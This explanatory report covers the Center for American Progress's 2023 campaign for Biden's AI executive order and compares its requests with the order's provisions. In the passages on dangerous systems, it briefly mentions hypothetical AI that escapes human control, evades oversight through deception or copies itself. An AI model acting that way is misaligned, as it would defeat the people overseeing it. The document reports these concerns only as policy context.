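# The Center for American Progress and Biden's Executive Order 14110 on Artificial Intelligence

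## Why did the Center for American Progress want an executive order on AI?

The Center for American Progress (CAP) is a progressive policy think tank in Washington, D.C. In April 2023 it called on President Joe Biden to issue an executive order on artificial intelligence. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. Between those dates, CAP argued for an order on its own, then with eight other organizations, then with about sixty. Throughout, it wanted Biden to make federal agencies follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles that the White House had published in October 2022.

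John Podesta, a former chief of staff to President Bill Clinton, founded CAP in 2003 as a Democratic alternative to conservative think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation. The Center for American Progress (2023) calls itself independent and nonpartisan, but The New Republic called it the Democratic Party's "mainstay think tank", and its leaders have moved between its offices and Democratic administrations. Neera Tanden ran CAP from 2011 to 2021 and then went to work for Biden. On May 5, 2023, ten days after CAP published its call for an order, the White House (2023) named her his domestic policy advisor. Despite these ties, her successor at CAP, Patrick Gaspard, left for the Texas border in September 2021 to protest the administration's treatment of Haitian migrants.

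Adam Conner wrote the Center for American Progress's April 2023 report, *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. He was the first head of CAP's technology policy team. He had opened Facebook's Washington office in 2007, spent seven years at the company, and later become the first Washington employee of the messaging firm Slack. CAP's announcement of his appointment quoted him explaining his move from industry. He wrote that after 2016 he could not avoid reexamining what technology had done to politics.

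### What a president can order, and what this one ordered

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention executive orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but Richards (2021), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Executive Orders*, notes wide agreement that the president has this power. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him. Within those limits, he can tell agencies how to buy and use AI, set them deadlines, and create bodies to coordinate them. He can also tell them to apply their existing statutory authority, the power to regulate that Congress has given them by law, to a technology those laws never mention.

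A president cannot use an executive order to give an agency authority that Congress has withheld, or to spend more than Congress has appropriated. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) lists the spending limit alongside the main advantage of executive orders, which is that the president can act without waiting for Congress to pass a bill or for an agency to finish making a rule. The next president can reverse an order just as quickly. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they were not legally required to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order the next year, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

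Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in Biden's order, across eight policy areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, AI bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the federal government's own use of AI, and international leadership. But Biden's authority was limited. He relied on an older statute, the Defense Production Act, to make companies report on the training and testing of certain powerful models. He could only encourage independent regulators to act, without deadlines. President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025.

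### The Blueprint and Alondra Nelson

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote the Blueprint after a year of consultation with industry, academia, civil society and others in government. It covers "automated systems", a term that takes in AI along with older and simpler software, and it rests on five principles:

- *Safe and effective systems.* People should have protection from systems that are dangerous or do not work.
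- *Algorithmic discrimination protections.* No one should face discrimination by an algorithm, and designers and users should treat people equitably.
- *Data privacy.* Protections against abusive data practices should come built in, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
- *Notice and explanation.* People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
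- *Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.* People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly put a problem right.

OSTP described practices for carrying out each principle. The Blueprint contains a disclaimer that it is not binding guidance for the public or for federal agencies, so an agency could ignore all five principles without breaking any rule.

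Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science, technology and inequality, led the team that wrote it. She worked at OSTP from 2021 to 2023 and performed the duties of its director for eight months. CAP then announced her appointment in *CAP Welcomes Dr. Alondra Nelson as a Distinguished Senior Fellow*. Two weeks before Conner's report appeared, she published a CAP column on the same theme, *AI Is Having a Moment*. She argued that legislation is slow, but that existing laws sometimes allow the quickest response to a new technology. As examples, she cited the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had made clear that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 applies to automated hiring tools, and the Copyright Office, which had confirmed that it would not register works without a human author.

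Conner thanked Nelson first in his acknowledgements and quoted her column in his conclusion. CAP was asking the president to put the Blueprint into force when Nelson, its lead author, was on CAP's staff. That gave CAP unusual knowledge of the Blueprint's purpose. It also means that CAP's praise of the Blueprint was not independent, so the support of other organizations later in the year counts for more in judging it.

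### The case in April 2023

Conner compared AI to social media, which had transformed communications but also strained democracies. Once again, he wrote, companies were rushing a new technology into a society unprepared for it, and government had no adequate response. "We cannot allow the Age of AI to be another age of self-regulation," Conner concluded. He saw one difference, which was that the researchers and executives who had built AI were themselves asking for regulation and warning of catastrophe. Without swift intervention, he thought, they would still keep up a commercial arms race to put products in front of as many people as possible.

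In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Conner was not hopeful about this proposal either. He thought competing business incentives made a pause unlikely, and added that it would leave many current and future harms untouched and would not help without a plan to accompany it.

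Conner thought the Blueprint already provided the plan. OSTP had done the consulting and drafting, but the Blueprint had no legal force. An executive order could give it force over the government's own AI. Some of the groundwork existed, since a December 2020 order from Trump's first term already required agencies to publish inventories of the AI they used. Alongside this central proposal, Conner made others, including plans for job losses and for potentially catastrophic AI systems.

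Conner argued that the president should act rather than Congress because Congress had passed no significant technology regulation in 25 years. If it did regulate AI, he reasoned, it would probably do so only once, so the law should rest on broad principles that would last. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had announced a framework for AI legislation that April but had not yet published the details. The Commerce Department had just asked for public comment on how to hold AI developers accountable, and Conner did not want Biden to wait for the results of that either.

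The weakness in this argument is that Conner's complaint was about private companies, yet the measure at the center of his report would bind federal agencies in their own use of AI. He had partial answers, since agencies could enforce existing law against companies that used AI, and contractors would have to assess the tools they used or deployed. He also told Axios, for *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order*, that one of the real powers of an order was to let the government live by its values in its own use of the technology. But he conceded that an order would not solve every problem AI created, and Axios pointed out that lasting rules would need Congress. His case is strongest as an argument that the president should act first, because he could, and that legislation should follow.

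### The letters and the strategy paper

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies and said it was developing an executive order. CAP no longer had to argue that Biden should issue one, and the dispute was now over what it should contain.

The Center for American Progress (2023) and eight other organizations wrote to Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris on August 3. The co-signers were four civil rights groups (the NAACP, UnidosUS, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights), Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Data & Society Research Institute. They asked for much more than Conner had in April, when he wanted agencies to apply the Blueprint to their own AI. The nine groups wanted it to bind contractors and recipients of federal grants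 as well, including state and local police departments that buy automated systems with federal money. They wanted no exemption for law enforcement or national security. Agencies would have 90 days to submit plans and a year from the signing of the order to carry them out. They could not deploy any system that fell short, and would have to stop using any that were already deployed.

The groups used the principle on algorithmic discrimination to show what this would mean in practice. Developers would have to use representative data. Independent evaluators would assess each system's impact and report in plain language. Testing for unequal effects would start before deployment and continue after it. The groups also asked agencies to adopt data minimization, which means collecting only the data a product or service needs.

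The groups worried that the administration would settle for something weaker than an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out the president's policies, was preparing guidance on federal use of AI, and the administration might just add the Blueprint to that guidance. Or it might tell agencies to apply the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for finding and reducing AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. The groups wanted both measures, but under an executive order rather than in place of one. An agency can complete a risk assessment and still use the system, whereas the groups wanted proof that a system was effective, safe and nondiscriminatory before any agency used it.

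The letter also partly addressed the gap in Conner's argument. The signatories pointed out that the federal government is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology, so its terms of purchase could shape the market. Alexandra Givens, who led the Center for Democracy and Technology, added in CAP's release on the letter, *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden To Protect Public*, that the government's conduct would be a model for private companies and other countries. Tanden, by then head of the Domestic Policy Council, was one of the seven officials who received copies of the letter, which is evidence of CAP's access to the White House but not of its influence there.

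A week later CAP published a much wider program, *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (Shahi and Conner, 2023), which revised a comment it had sent to OSTP on July 7. Megan Shahi, CAP's director of technology policy, and Conner repeated the call for an order and asked for a national AI strategy by the end of 2023. Their additions were mostly proposals for Congress. They wanted it to write two of the five principles, on safe and effective systems and on algorithmic discrimination, into statute. They also wanted it to require government approval before anyone deployed the highest-risk applications, ban some uses, and consider letting the president temporarily withdraw a dangerous AI system from interstate commerce. They asked Congress to delegate these powers in specific terms because the Supreme Court had begun to strike down major regulations that lacked clear congressional authorization.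 They also proposed a job guarantee for workers displaced by AI, and the accompanying release, *CAP Urges National AI Strategy to Address Jobs, National Security, Civil Rights*, adds a general monopoly tax.

In that release's summary, CAP also mistakenly called for an executive order to make the Blueprint "binding U.S. law", which no executive order could do for the country at large. The paper's detailed recommendations instead propose an executive order for the government's own AI and a statute for everyone else's.

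Business groups objected within days. On August 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023) that a mandatory Blueprint would make the country less competitive. It complained that the administration had developed the document without adequately involving those it affected. It also correctly noted that the administration itself had called the Blueprint a white paper, not government policy, which was why CAP wanted an order. The two sides disagreed about consultation, since Conner had described a year of extensive engagement that included industry.

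The Center for American Progress (2023) sent the White House the second coalition letter on September 5. It lists 63 names, though one Missouri voting-rights group seems to appear twice, under its full name and an abbreviation. All nine August signatories signed again. The new signatories included three large unions (the American Federation of Teachers, the Communications Workers of America and the Service Employees International Union) and disability-rights, faith and consumer groups.

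The September letter added little of substance to the August text, but more organizations backed it. The signatories cut the text to five demands and listed antitrust law alongside civil rights law among the statutes they wanted agencies to enforce. They also strengthened their warning about substitutes, saying they "would not consider it sufficient" for the administration to put the Blueprint into the OMB guidance or to direct agencies to the NIST framework. The White House had given them little encouragement. Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023) noted that the White House had previously described the Blueprint as a voluntary guide.

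Some Democrats in Congress repeated the September coalition's demand. On October 11, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2023) released a letter in which five senators and eleven representatives urged Biden to incorporate the Blueprint into the order. Biden signed the order nineteen days later.

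## How much of what CAP asked for was in the order?

On the day Biden signed the order, the Center for American Progress said that it included "many of the principles" CAP had been calling for since April. That is loosely accurate. Conner made twelve recommendations in April, each under its own heading, and ten of them have some counterpart in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). But only one of the ten, the creation of a White House council on AI, was adopted roughly as he had proposed. For the other nine, the order addressed the same problem with a different measure, often a weaker one.

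In the table, "adopted" means Biden ordered the main thing Conner asked for, and "adopted in changed form" means he addressed the same problem by other means. The numbers in parentheses refer to sections of the order.

| Request | What the order did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Create a White House council on AI with three co-chairs | Created the council, under a single chair (12) | Adopted |
| Make agencies apply the Blueprint to their own AI, with plans due in 90 days | Told OMB to require safeguards, partly drawn from the Blueprint, for uses that affect rights or safety (10.1(b)) | Adopted in changed form |
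| Assess all AI tools of agencies and contractors under the NIST framework, and publish summaries | Drew on the framework for the same safeguards and expanded public reporting, with no general duty on contractors (10.1(b), (d), (e)) | Adopted in changed form |
| Have agencies use their existing statutory authority on AI, and publish plans for doing so | Directed some agencies and encouraged independent regulators, with no published plans (5.3, 7.1, 8(a)) | Adopted in changed form |
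| Have every agency assess how AI affects the rules it enforces, and address AI in future rules | Ordered reviews, guidance and strategies in particular sectors (4.3, 7.3, 8) | Adopted in changed form |
| Amend Executive Order 12866 so that every new regulation includes an analysis of AI | Nothing | Absent |
| Prepare a national plan for job losses | Ordered two reports, and guidance for employers (6) | Adopted in changed form |
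| Give the White House Competition Council the task of keeping the AI market fair | Gave the task to agencies and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to act (5.3) | Adopted in changed form |
| Assess AI systems that could threaten public safety | Ordered studies of weapons risks, and reporting by developers (4.2, 4.4) | Adopted in changed form |
| Commission a report on AI for the public good and access to government services | Commissioned a report on AI in scientific research (5.2(h)) | Absent |
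| Draw up blueprints for using commercial AI in government services | Made it easier for agencies to buy and use commercial AI (10.1(f)–(h)) | Adopted in changed form |
| Study how to track the hardware and models behind advanced AI | Made companies report large computing clusters and powerful models (4.2) | Adopted in changed form |

### The council and the Blueprint

Conner wanted three White House offices to share the chair of the new council: the Domestic Policy Council, the National Economic Council and OSTP. Biden gave it to his deputy chief of staff for policy. According to the White House (2024), Deputy Chief of Staff Bruce Reed convened the council the following January. The heads of all three offices were among the 28 named members. The chair could also invite independent agencies, as Conner had suggested. Conner had also wanted the council to develop AI legislation for Biden to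 send to Congress. Section 12 of the order covers the formulation of AI policy in general but does not mention legislation.

The Blueprint was the center of CAP's campaign, but Biden did not order agencies to follow it. Instead, in section 10.1(b), he gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance setting required minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. He listed six practices from the Blueprint and the NIST framework, to apply "where appropriate": consulting the public, assessing data quality, looking for and reducing discrimination, giving notice of AI use, monitoring systems after deployment, and offering human consideration and a remedy to people who received an adverse decision.

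Four of the Blueprint's five principles are recognizable in that list. The fifth, data privacy, is missing, although Biden dealt with it separately in section 9. The list also offers less protection than the Blueprint in places. People would be notified of an AI system but not necessarily told how it had contributed to a decision, and they could seek a remedy but had no right to opt out beforehand.

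Biden's timetable was slower too. Under Conner's 90-day deadline, counted from the signing, agencies would have had to submit their plans by late January 2024, but OMB's guidance was not due until late March. Biden also exempted AI in national security systems, leaving it to a separate memorandum (4.8), and defined "agency" to exclude the independent regulators (3(a)).

Biden was firmer than Conner in other respects. Each agency would have a Chief AI Officer with primary responsibility for its use of AI, and OMB would list the uses that it presumed to affect rights or safety. This presumption would make it harder for an agency to argue that the safeguards did not apply. CAP and its allies had warned in September that OMB guidance could not replace an executive order. Biden issued an order, but left OMB to decide most of what the guidance would require.

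### Contractors and new regulations

Conner's best way to reach private companies was through federal contracts. He wanted Biden to use the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 to make contractors and subcontractors assess any AI tools they used or deployed under the NIST framework. He also wanted the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which oversees the government's purchasing rules, to expedite the necessary regulation.

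Biden imposed no such duty and did not cite the 1949 act. He told OMB to find a way to align contracts for AI systems with its guidance, and to advise agencies on independent evaluation of vendors' claims. Those measures apply to AI that the government buys, not to AI that a contractor uses to run its own business. The closest provision is section 7.3(a), which gave the Labor Department a year to publish guidance for contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring. The order also gave the acquisition council the small task of considering changes to the purchasing rules in light of later guidance on labeling AI-generated content.

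The order came somewhat closer to CAP's request for public summaries. OMB would require public reporting on compliance with its guidance and, as appropriate, expand what agencies reported each year about managing the risks of their AI. The public would learn more than it did from the existing inventories, but the order did not require agencies to publish a summary of each assessment.

The clearest omission is a change to Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order that governs how agencies plan and review regulations. Conner wanted it to require agencies to state how each new rule would or would not apply to AI tools. They already had to do something similar for effects on small businesses. If the Department of Health and Human Services proposed new civil rights protections for Medicare patients, for example, it would have to say whether they covered AI used by doctors and hospitals. Biden could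 have made this change himself, but Executive Order 14110 contains nothing like it, and CAP asked again in 2024.

Biden did more with existing regulations, though unevenly. OMB had told agencies in 2020 to identify their statutory authority over AI, and Conner wanted each agency to update that work and publish a plan for using its authority. Biden instead chose particular agencies and problems. He told the Department of Housing and Urban Development to issue guidance on tenant-screening systems within 180 days, and gave Health and Human Services a year to develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development. He encouraged independent regulators to consider using their full range of powers, including new rules, but only "as they deem appropriate" (8(a)).

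### Jobs, competition and public services

Conner proposed that the new council work with the Labor, Commerce and Treasury departments and the president's Council of Economic Advisers on a national plan for job losses. Biden ordered two reports, both due in 180 days. The economic advisers would study the effects of AI on the labor market. The Labor Department would examine whether programs such as unemployment insurance could help displaced workers, and identify ways to strengthen that support, including through legislation. This information would be needed for a national plan, but Biden did not order one. He also did not include the job guarantee that the Center for American Progress requested in August, while the order was in preparation.

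Biden did more about working conditions, which Conner's recommendation on jobs had not covered. The Labor Department was to publish voluntary principles for employers on job quality and collecting data about workers. It would also make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work.

On competition, Conner worried that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on a few leading cloud computing companies. He wanted the White House Competition Council and the new AI council to investigate. Biden shared the concern, and section 2(b) of the order lists computing power and cloud storage among the assets that dominant firms could use against competitors. But he did not order an investigation or give the Competition Council a role. He told agencies working on AI policy to use their powers to promote competition, and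 encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider doing the same. He also directed help to small companies, including priority for up to $2 million in prize money for business accelerators that offer AI training and assistance.

One of Conner's two proposals for public services was a report on how AI could widen access to housing, health and food programs, based largely on public discussions with the communities most affected. Biden's report on AI and "major societal and global challenges" was about scientific research and came from a different advisory body. This verdict is the most debatable in the table, because Biden also ordered a plan and guidance on automated systems in public benefits (7.2(b)) that addressed access and appeals. These covered part of Conner's subject, but only for programs under two departments.

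His other proposal was for blueprints showing how commercial AI could answer the public's questions and help deliver services. Biden concentrated on getting the tools to agencies. He ordered that generative AI get priority in the government's approval process for cloud products, asked for help with purchasing, and discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright.

### Dangerous systems and the computers that train them

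Conner asked for an assessment of the most dangerous uses of AI, up to "runaway artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks and has escaped human control. He also wanted the National Security Council and OSTP to set out what a president could legally do about such a system. He noted that two administrations had found it difficult to act against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and thought a president might have similar trouble with a dangerous AI system built in the United States.

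Biden did not use the term "artificial general intelligence" in the order, but he addressed part of the same fear. He created a category of "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Developers would have to report the results of certain safety tests, including any they had run of a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Biden also ordered a Homeland Security report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with recommendations for regulation. He did not ask anyone to review his own power to stop a dangerous system.

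Biden went further than CAP on tracking hardware. Conner had asked the Commerce Department only to study options, including security features built into chips and licenses for chips and large clusters. Biden told the department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own thresholds, this covered clusters in a single data center, with fast internal networks, that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The reporting rules for models applied to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster at the threshold would need at least eleven and a half days at its theoretical maximum to perform 10²⁶ operations. Biden did not require licenses or the tracking of individual chips.

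### What CAP had not asked for

The duties on developers were the order's strongest measure against private companies, and they appear neither in Conner's report nor in the letter that the Center for American Progress sent OSTP in July. Under the Defense Production Act, companies building or planning dual-use foundation models would have to tell the government about their training runs and how they protected them. They would also have to disclose who held the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior. In its July letter, CAP favored audits and assessments of private AI systems, but as part of future regulation, while Biden relied on an existing law. Nelson had recommended using existing laws in her April column, but CAP had not proposed using the Defense Production Act for this purpose.

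Several other parts of the order were in neither CAP document. Biden sought to speed up visas for AI specialists, started a pilot program to give researchers access to computing power and data, and ordered guidance on patents for inventions made with AI. He also ordered a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a biological weapon.

Biden did not meet some of the requests in CAP's July letter. CAP wanted a report on the benefits and harms of AI for the climate, including carbon emissions from computing, but Biden asked the Energy Department to report on how AI could improve the electric grid. CAP also proposed a detailed program for protecting elections. The order has no provision on elections, although its work on detecting AI-generated content overlaps with CAP's request for tools to identify deepfakes. Finally, CAP wanted guidance in place before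 generative AI became available by default in federal workers' office software. Biden allowed 180 days for the guidance while urging agencies to provide access to generative AI, with safeguards, for low-risk tasks.

### Did CAP influence the order?

In its signing-day statement, CAP made claims about what the order included but did not take credit for any of it, and the order does not credit CAP with any provision. Drafts, correspondence or records of meetings might show that CAP influenced the order. The published texts show only a resemblance, which is weak evidence of influence here.

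Part of the problem is the order's size. Harris and Jaikaran counted more than 100 actions in it, so almost any organization with a dozen proposals on AI could have found some of its own there. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar comparison for RAND, a research organization. In a September 2024 letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz, its senior Republican, wrote that the order captured all six recommendations that a RAND official had made in congressional testimony. Cruz was making a partisan case that RAND had shaped the order. But if such matches proved influence, RAND would have a stronger claim than CAP.

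Many of CAP's proposals were already circulating, some of them inside the administration. The government itself had written the Blueprint and the NIST framework. On April 25, 2023, the day CAP published Conner's report, the Justice Department and three other agencies issued a joint statement on enforcing existing law against discrimination by automated systems, so the statement cannot have been a response to his request that agencies use their existing authority. Conner also quoted the government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which had recommended in a draft report that the White House encourage agencies to adopt the NIST framework or something similar. He credited the idea of tracking chips to two outside researchers, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Yonadav Shavit of Harvard.

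CAP's work with allies makes its own contribution harder to isolate. By July, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was leading a group of more than 63 organizations that wanted the Blueprint to be binding. Shahi and Conner noted that CAP had contributed to the Leadership Conference's submission to OSTP and signed it. If the civil rights groups influenced the White House, CAP deserves some of the credit, but the order's text doesn't show how much.

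Biden adopted none of the details most particular to CAP, which were the amendment to Executive Order 12866, the three co-chairs and the Competition Council's role. When CAP repeated the amendment proposal in July, it cited only its own April report in support. By the time of the order, Tanden, CAP's former president, was running one of the three offices that Conner had wanted as co-chairs, but she received a seat on the council and not the chair. CAP's connections evidently did not let it dictate details, though they could still have helped it make the general case.

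The best circumstantial evidence of CAP's influence concerns the Blueprint. The White House had described it as a voluntary guide, CAP and its allies spent months asking Biden to make it binding, and he then required safeguards that drew on it. That sequence is consistent with a successful campaign, but OMB was already preparing guidance on federal AI before the coalition wrote its letters, and it could well have used the White House's own Blueprint without being asked.

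## What did CAP praise, and what did it say was missing?

CAP's first response to the order was almost all praise. In it, the only gap Alondra Nelson named was that some protections would need an act of Congress. In June 2024, CAP published a detailed account of what was missing, in a report with more than 80 recommendations for using existing laws.

### Nelson's statement

CAP released Nelson's statement on October 30, 2023, while Biden was still "expected to sign" the order. CAP disclosed that she had helped lead the development of the Blueprint, so readers could tell she was judging an order based partly on her own work. CAP also wrote that Biden's approach "encompasses the framework" of the Blueprint. That was generous, since Biden had not ordered agencies to follow the Blueprint, an omission Nelson did not mention.

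Nelson began by praising the administration for acting "quickly, decisively, and within the full range of its authority". The praise for speed is easy to defend, since Biden signed the order about six months after Conner's report and a year after the White House published the Blueprint. The remark about authority is ambiguous. If Nelson meant that Biden had used all his powers, CAP's own report later contradicted her. Even at the time, Biden could have tried Conner's proposals on contractors and on Executive Order 12866 without Congress.

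Nelson also praised the order for addressing harms to "vulnerable and marginalized communities". In it, Biden wrote that his administration would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people too often denied equal opportunity, and he gave agencies specific tasks on housing, health care and public benefits. In August, CAP and its allies had wanted no exemption for law enforcement, but Nelson did not discuss how the order treated police use of AI.

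She mostly described what ought to happen for workers and industry. She wrote that workplaces should respect workers' rights and that profit motives alone should not guide the future of AI. The order contains similar principles, including that workers should have a say through collective bargaining.

She identified one gap, which was that privacy protections and other important guardrails needed action from Congress. This was hardly a criticism of Biden, since he could not create a general privacy law by executive order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) noted the same day that he was again asking Congress for privacy legislation.

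### Did the order guarantee watermarks?

Nelson's strongest claim was that the order "ensures that consumers know when AI systems are in use", through watermarking and other ways of authenticating content. Watermarking AI-generated text, images or sound means embedding a signal that software can detect. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), does not guarantee that consumers will know when AI systems are in use.

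Section 4.5 gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on methods for labeling, detecting and authenticating content, and another 180 days to develop guidance on the existing tools. OMB then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they produced or published. If Commerce had used all its time, OMB's guidance would have been due in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order. Section 4.5 did not require any company to watermark its content.

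NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, released its final report on synthetic content on November 20, 2024 (NIST, 2025). *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST, 2024) is an overview of technical approaches, and companies could ignore it.

Even universal watermarking would not have achieved what Nelson described. A watermark can show that AI made a picture, but a rejected tenant could not use one to learn that a landlord's software scored the application. The Blueprint's principle of notice covers the tenant's case, and Nelson conflated it with watermarking. She may have mistaken a goal for a result, because Biden wrote in section 2(a) that his administration would "help develop" labeling so that Americans could recognize AI-generated content. Her statement that transparency should start with the government's own use of AI had better support, since the order did call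 for notice and public reporting there.

### Other reactions on the day

EPIC's view was closest to CAP's. It called the order "landmark" but was more specific than CAP about what it wanted next. Its executive director, Alan Butler, said that without a strong privacy law there would be "no meaningful limits" on how companies collect and use data for AI. EPIC also pointed out that federal grants help police departments, schools and benefits agencies buy AI systems, so the government could set standards for developers through its grants and purchases. CAP's coalition had made much the same argument in August, but Nelson left it out.

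Other advocacy groups wanted more from Biden himself. The progressive news site Common Dreams collected their statements. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, which had signed both coalition letters with CAP, called the order "a vital step" but "only a first step". He wanted both agency regulation and legislation. Demand Progress applauded Biden's leadership and warned that the largest technology companies were already absorbing small AI developers. Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future was the most critical. She feared that agencies would do "the bare minimum", and said the order left a "gaping hole" by not restricting law enforcement's use of tools such as predictive policing and facial recognition.

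Business and free-market groups, by contrast, worried about overregulation. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned that "red tape" could stall innovation and help China, according to The Washington Times (2023). It argued that existing laws already dealt with many concerns about AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the administration might turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime".

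The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023) was milder than the Chamber's August attack on a mandatory Blueprint. The Chamber welcomed the measures on skilled workers and technical standards. It objected that short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for consultation, and it told regulators to respect the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of great economic or political importance.

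CAP was among the order's warmest supporters. It called for legislation, but so did Biden and Schumer. Unlike Weissman and Seeley George, Nelson did not fault Biden on anything within his power to do alone. She also offered CAP's help in carrying out the order, and its hope of taking part in that work gave CAP a reason to be gracious on signing day.

### The June 2024 report

CAP was much more specific the following June, when it published *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* with Governing for Impact (GFI), a regulatory policy group. The report covers the White House, the Labor and Education departments, and the housing and financial regulators. It has no chapter on the Federal Trade Commission or the Commerce Department, which the authors thought were already making progress. Conner, one of the eight authors, still called the order "laudable" in the accompanying release, *CAP and GFI Detail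 Untapped Executive Authority To Regulate AI*.

In the chapter *The White House*, CAP and GFI wrote that much of the White House's work on AI had gone into broad principles, targeted tasks for agencies, and the government's own use of AI. The OMB guidance, which became final in March 2024, covers the government's own use. It lists 28 purposes for which OMB presumes that AI affects people's safety or rights, and agencies that use AI for them must follow minimum practices such as impact assessments and real-world testing. Private employers that use the same software for their own staff have no such duty, so CAP and GFI looked for powers the government already had over private use. Conner's April 2023 report had proposed much less that would apply to private companies.

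### Grants, contractors and new regulations

The proposal on federal grants would have extended the OMB guidance to outside organizations that receive federal money. Under OMB's general rules for awards, agencies already consider an applicant's finances, management and past performance. CAP and GFI suggested that agencies also consider the risks of the applicant's AI and what the applicant was doing about them. Agencies could announce the requirement when they invited applications, and publish the results of the analysis with the award. Agencies could also be urged, in separate guidance, to attach conditions to grants and loans, using safeguards like those for the government's own AI.

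This was more cautious than the coalition's August 2023 demand that the Blueprint bind grant recipients. Agencies could impose conditions only where the law governing each grant allowed it, and CAP and GFI conceded that someone still had to work out what an AI risk analysis for grants should include.

Federal contractors employ about one in five American workers, but the order asked only for guidance on discrimination in their hiring. The Labor Department published that guidance in April 2024 and warned contractors that they could not pass their legal responsibilities on to their software vendors. Employers also use AI to track workers' time, set their pace and decide their pay, and CAP and GFI thought that neither the order nor the OMB guidance was likely to cover these uses.

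They returned to the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, the 1949 law that Conner had wanted Biden to use. A binding rule would require contractors to test management software before using it, monitor it afterwards, and tell employees when it affected them. It would also set requirements on quotas and the pace of work, and protect workers' privacy.

The legal difficulty is that rules under the 1949 act must promote economy and efficiency in federal purchasing. Three federal appeals courts had blocked Biden's COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors' employees, and one of them, the Fifth Circuit, cited the major questions doctrine. A Texas court had also blocked his contractor minimum wage in three states, although the Tenth Circuit had upheld it for seasonal recreation workers. CAP and GFI replied that the Fifth Circuit had objected to regulating employees' conduct, whereas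 their rule would regulate employers. They added that software testing would cost contractors less than raising wages and would make them more dependable suppliers. A court had accepted similar reasoning when it upheld George W. Bush's requirement that contractors check whether new employees could legally work. The argument is persuasive for testing and monitoring but weaker for limits on the pace of work, which look more like labor regulation than quality control.

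The third proposal revived Conner's idea of an AI assessment in regulatory review. Agencies would briefly assess how each significant new regulation might affect AI, and how regulated companies' use of AI might stop the regulation from working. Conner had wanted a statement with every new rule, not just significant ones. If the Labor Department were writing a rule on overtime, for example, it might have to consider whether employers' timekeeping software rounded away some of the hours. Biden could have required these assessments by amending Executive Order 12866, as Conner had asked, or by issuing a new order or a presidential memorandum.

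CAP and GFI also thought Biden could go further with powers he was already using. He had relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report on future models, but they argued the act would also let him demand information about models already on the market. They wanted the National Security Council to plan for an AI emergency and set criteria for when the president should act. They also made a strained suggestion about the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers threats that come at least substantially from abroad. They proposed exploring whether an American model might qualify as such a threat because it ran on foreign-made chips.

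### The list of powers that agencies never finished

An agency that wants to apply old laws to AI first needs to know which ones it can use. In 2019, Trump ordered a review of agencies' powers to regulate AI. *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2020), then gave agencies until May 17, 2021 to list the statutes that let them regulate AI, the information they collected from companies about it, and any rules they were planning. They had to post the results online.

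CAP wanted the inventory so that agencies could regulate more, while Vought wanted it as part of a policy of restraint. He told agencies to avoid regulation that needlessly hampered innovation and asked them to report regulatory barriers to AI.

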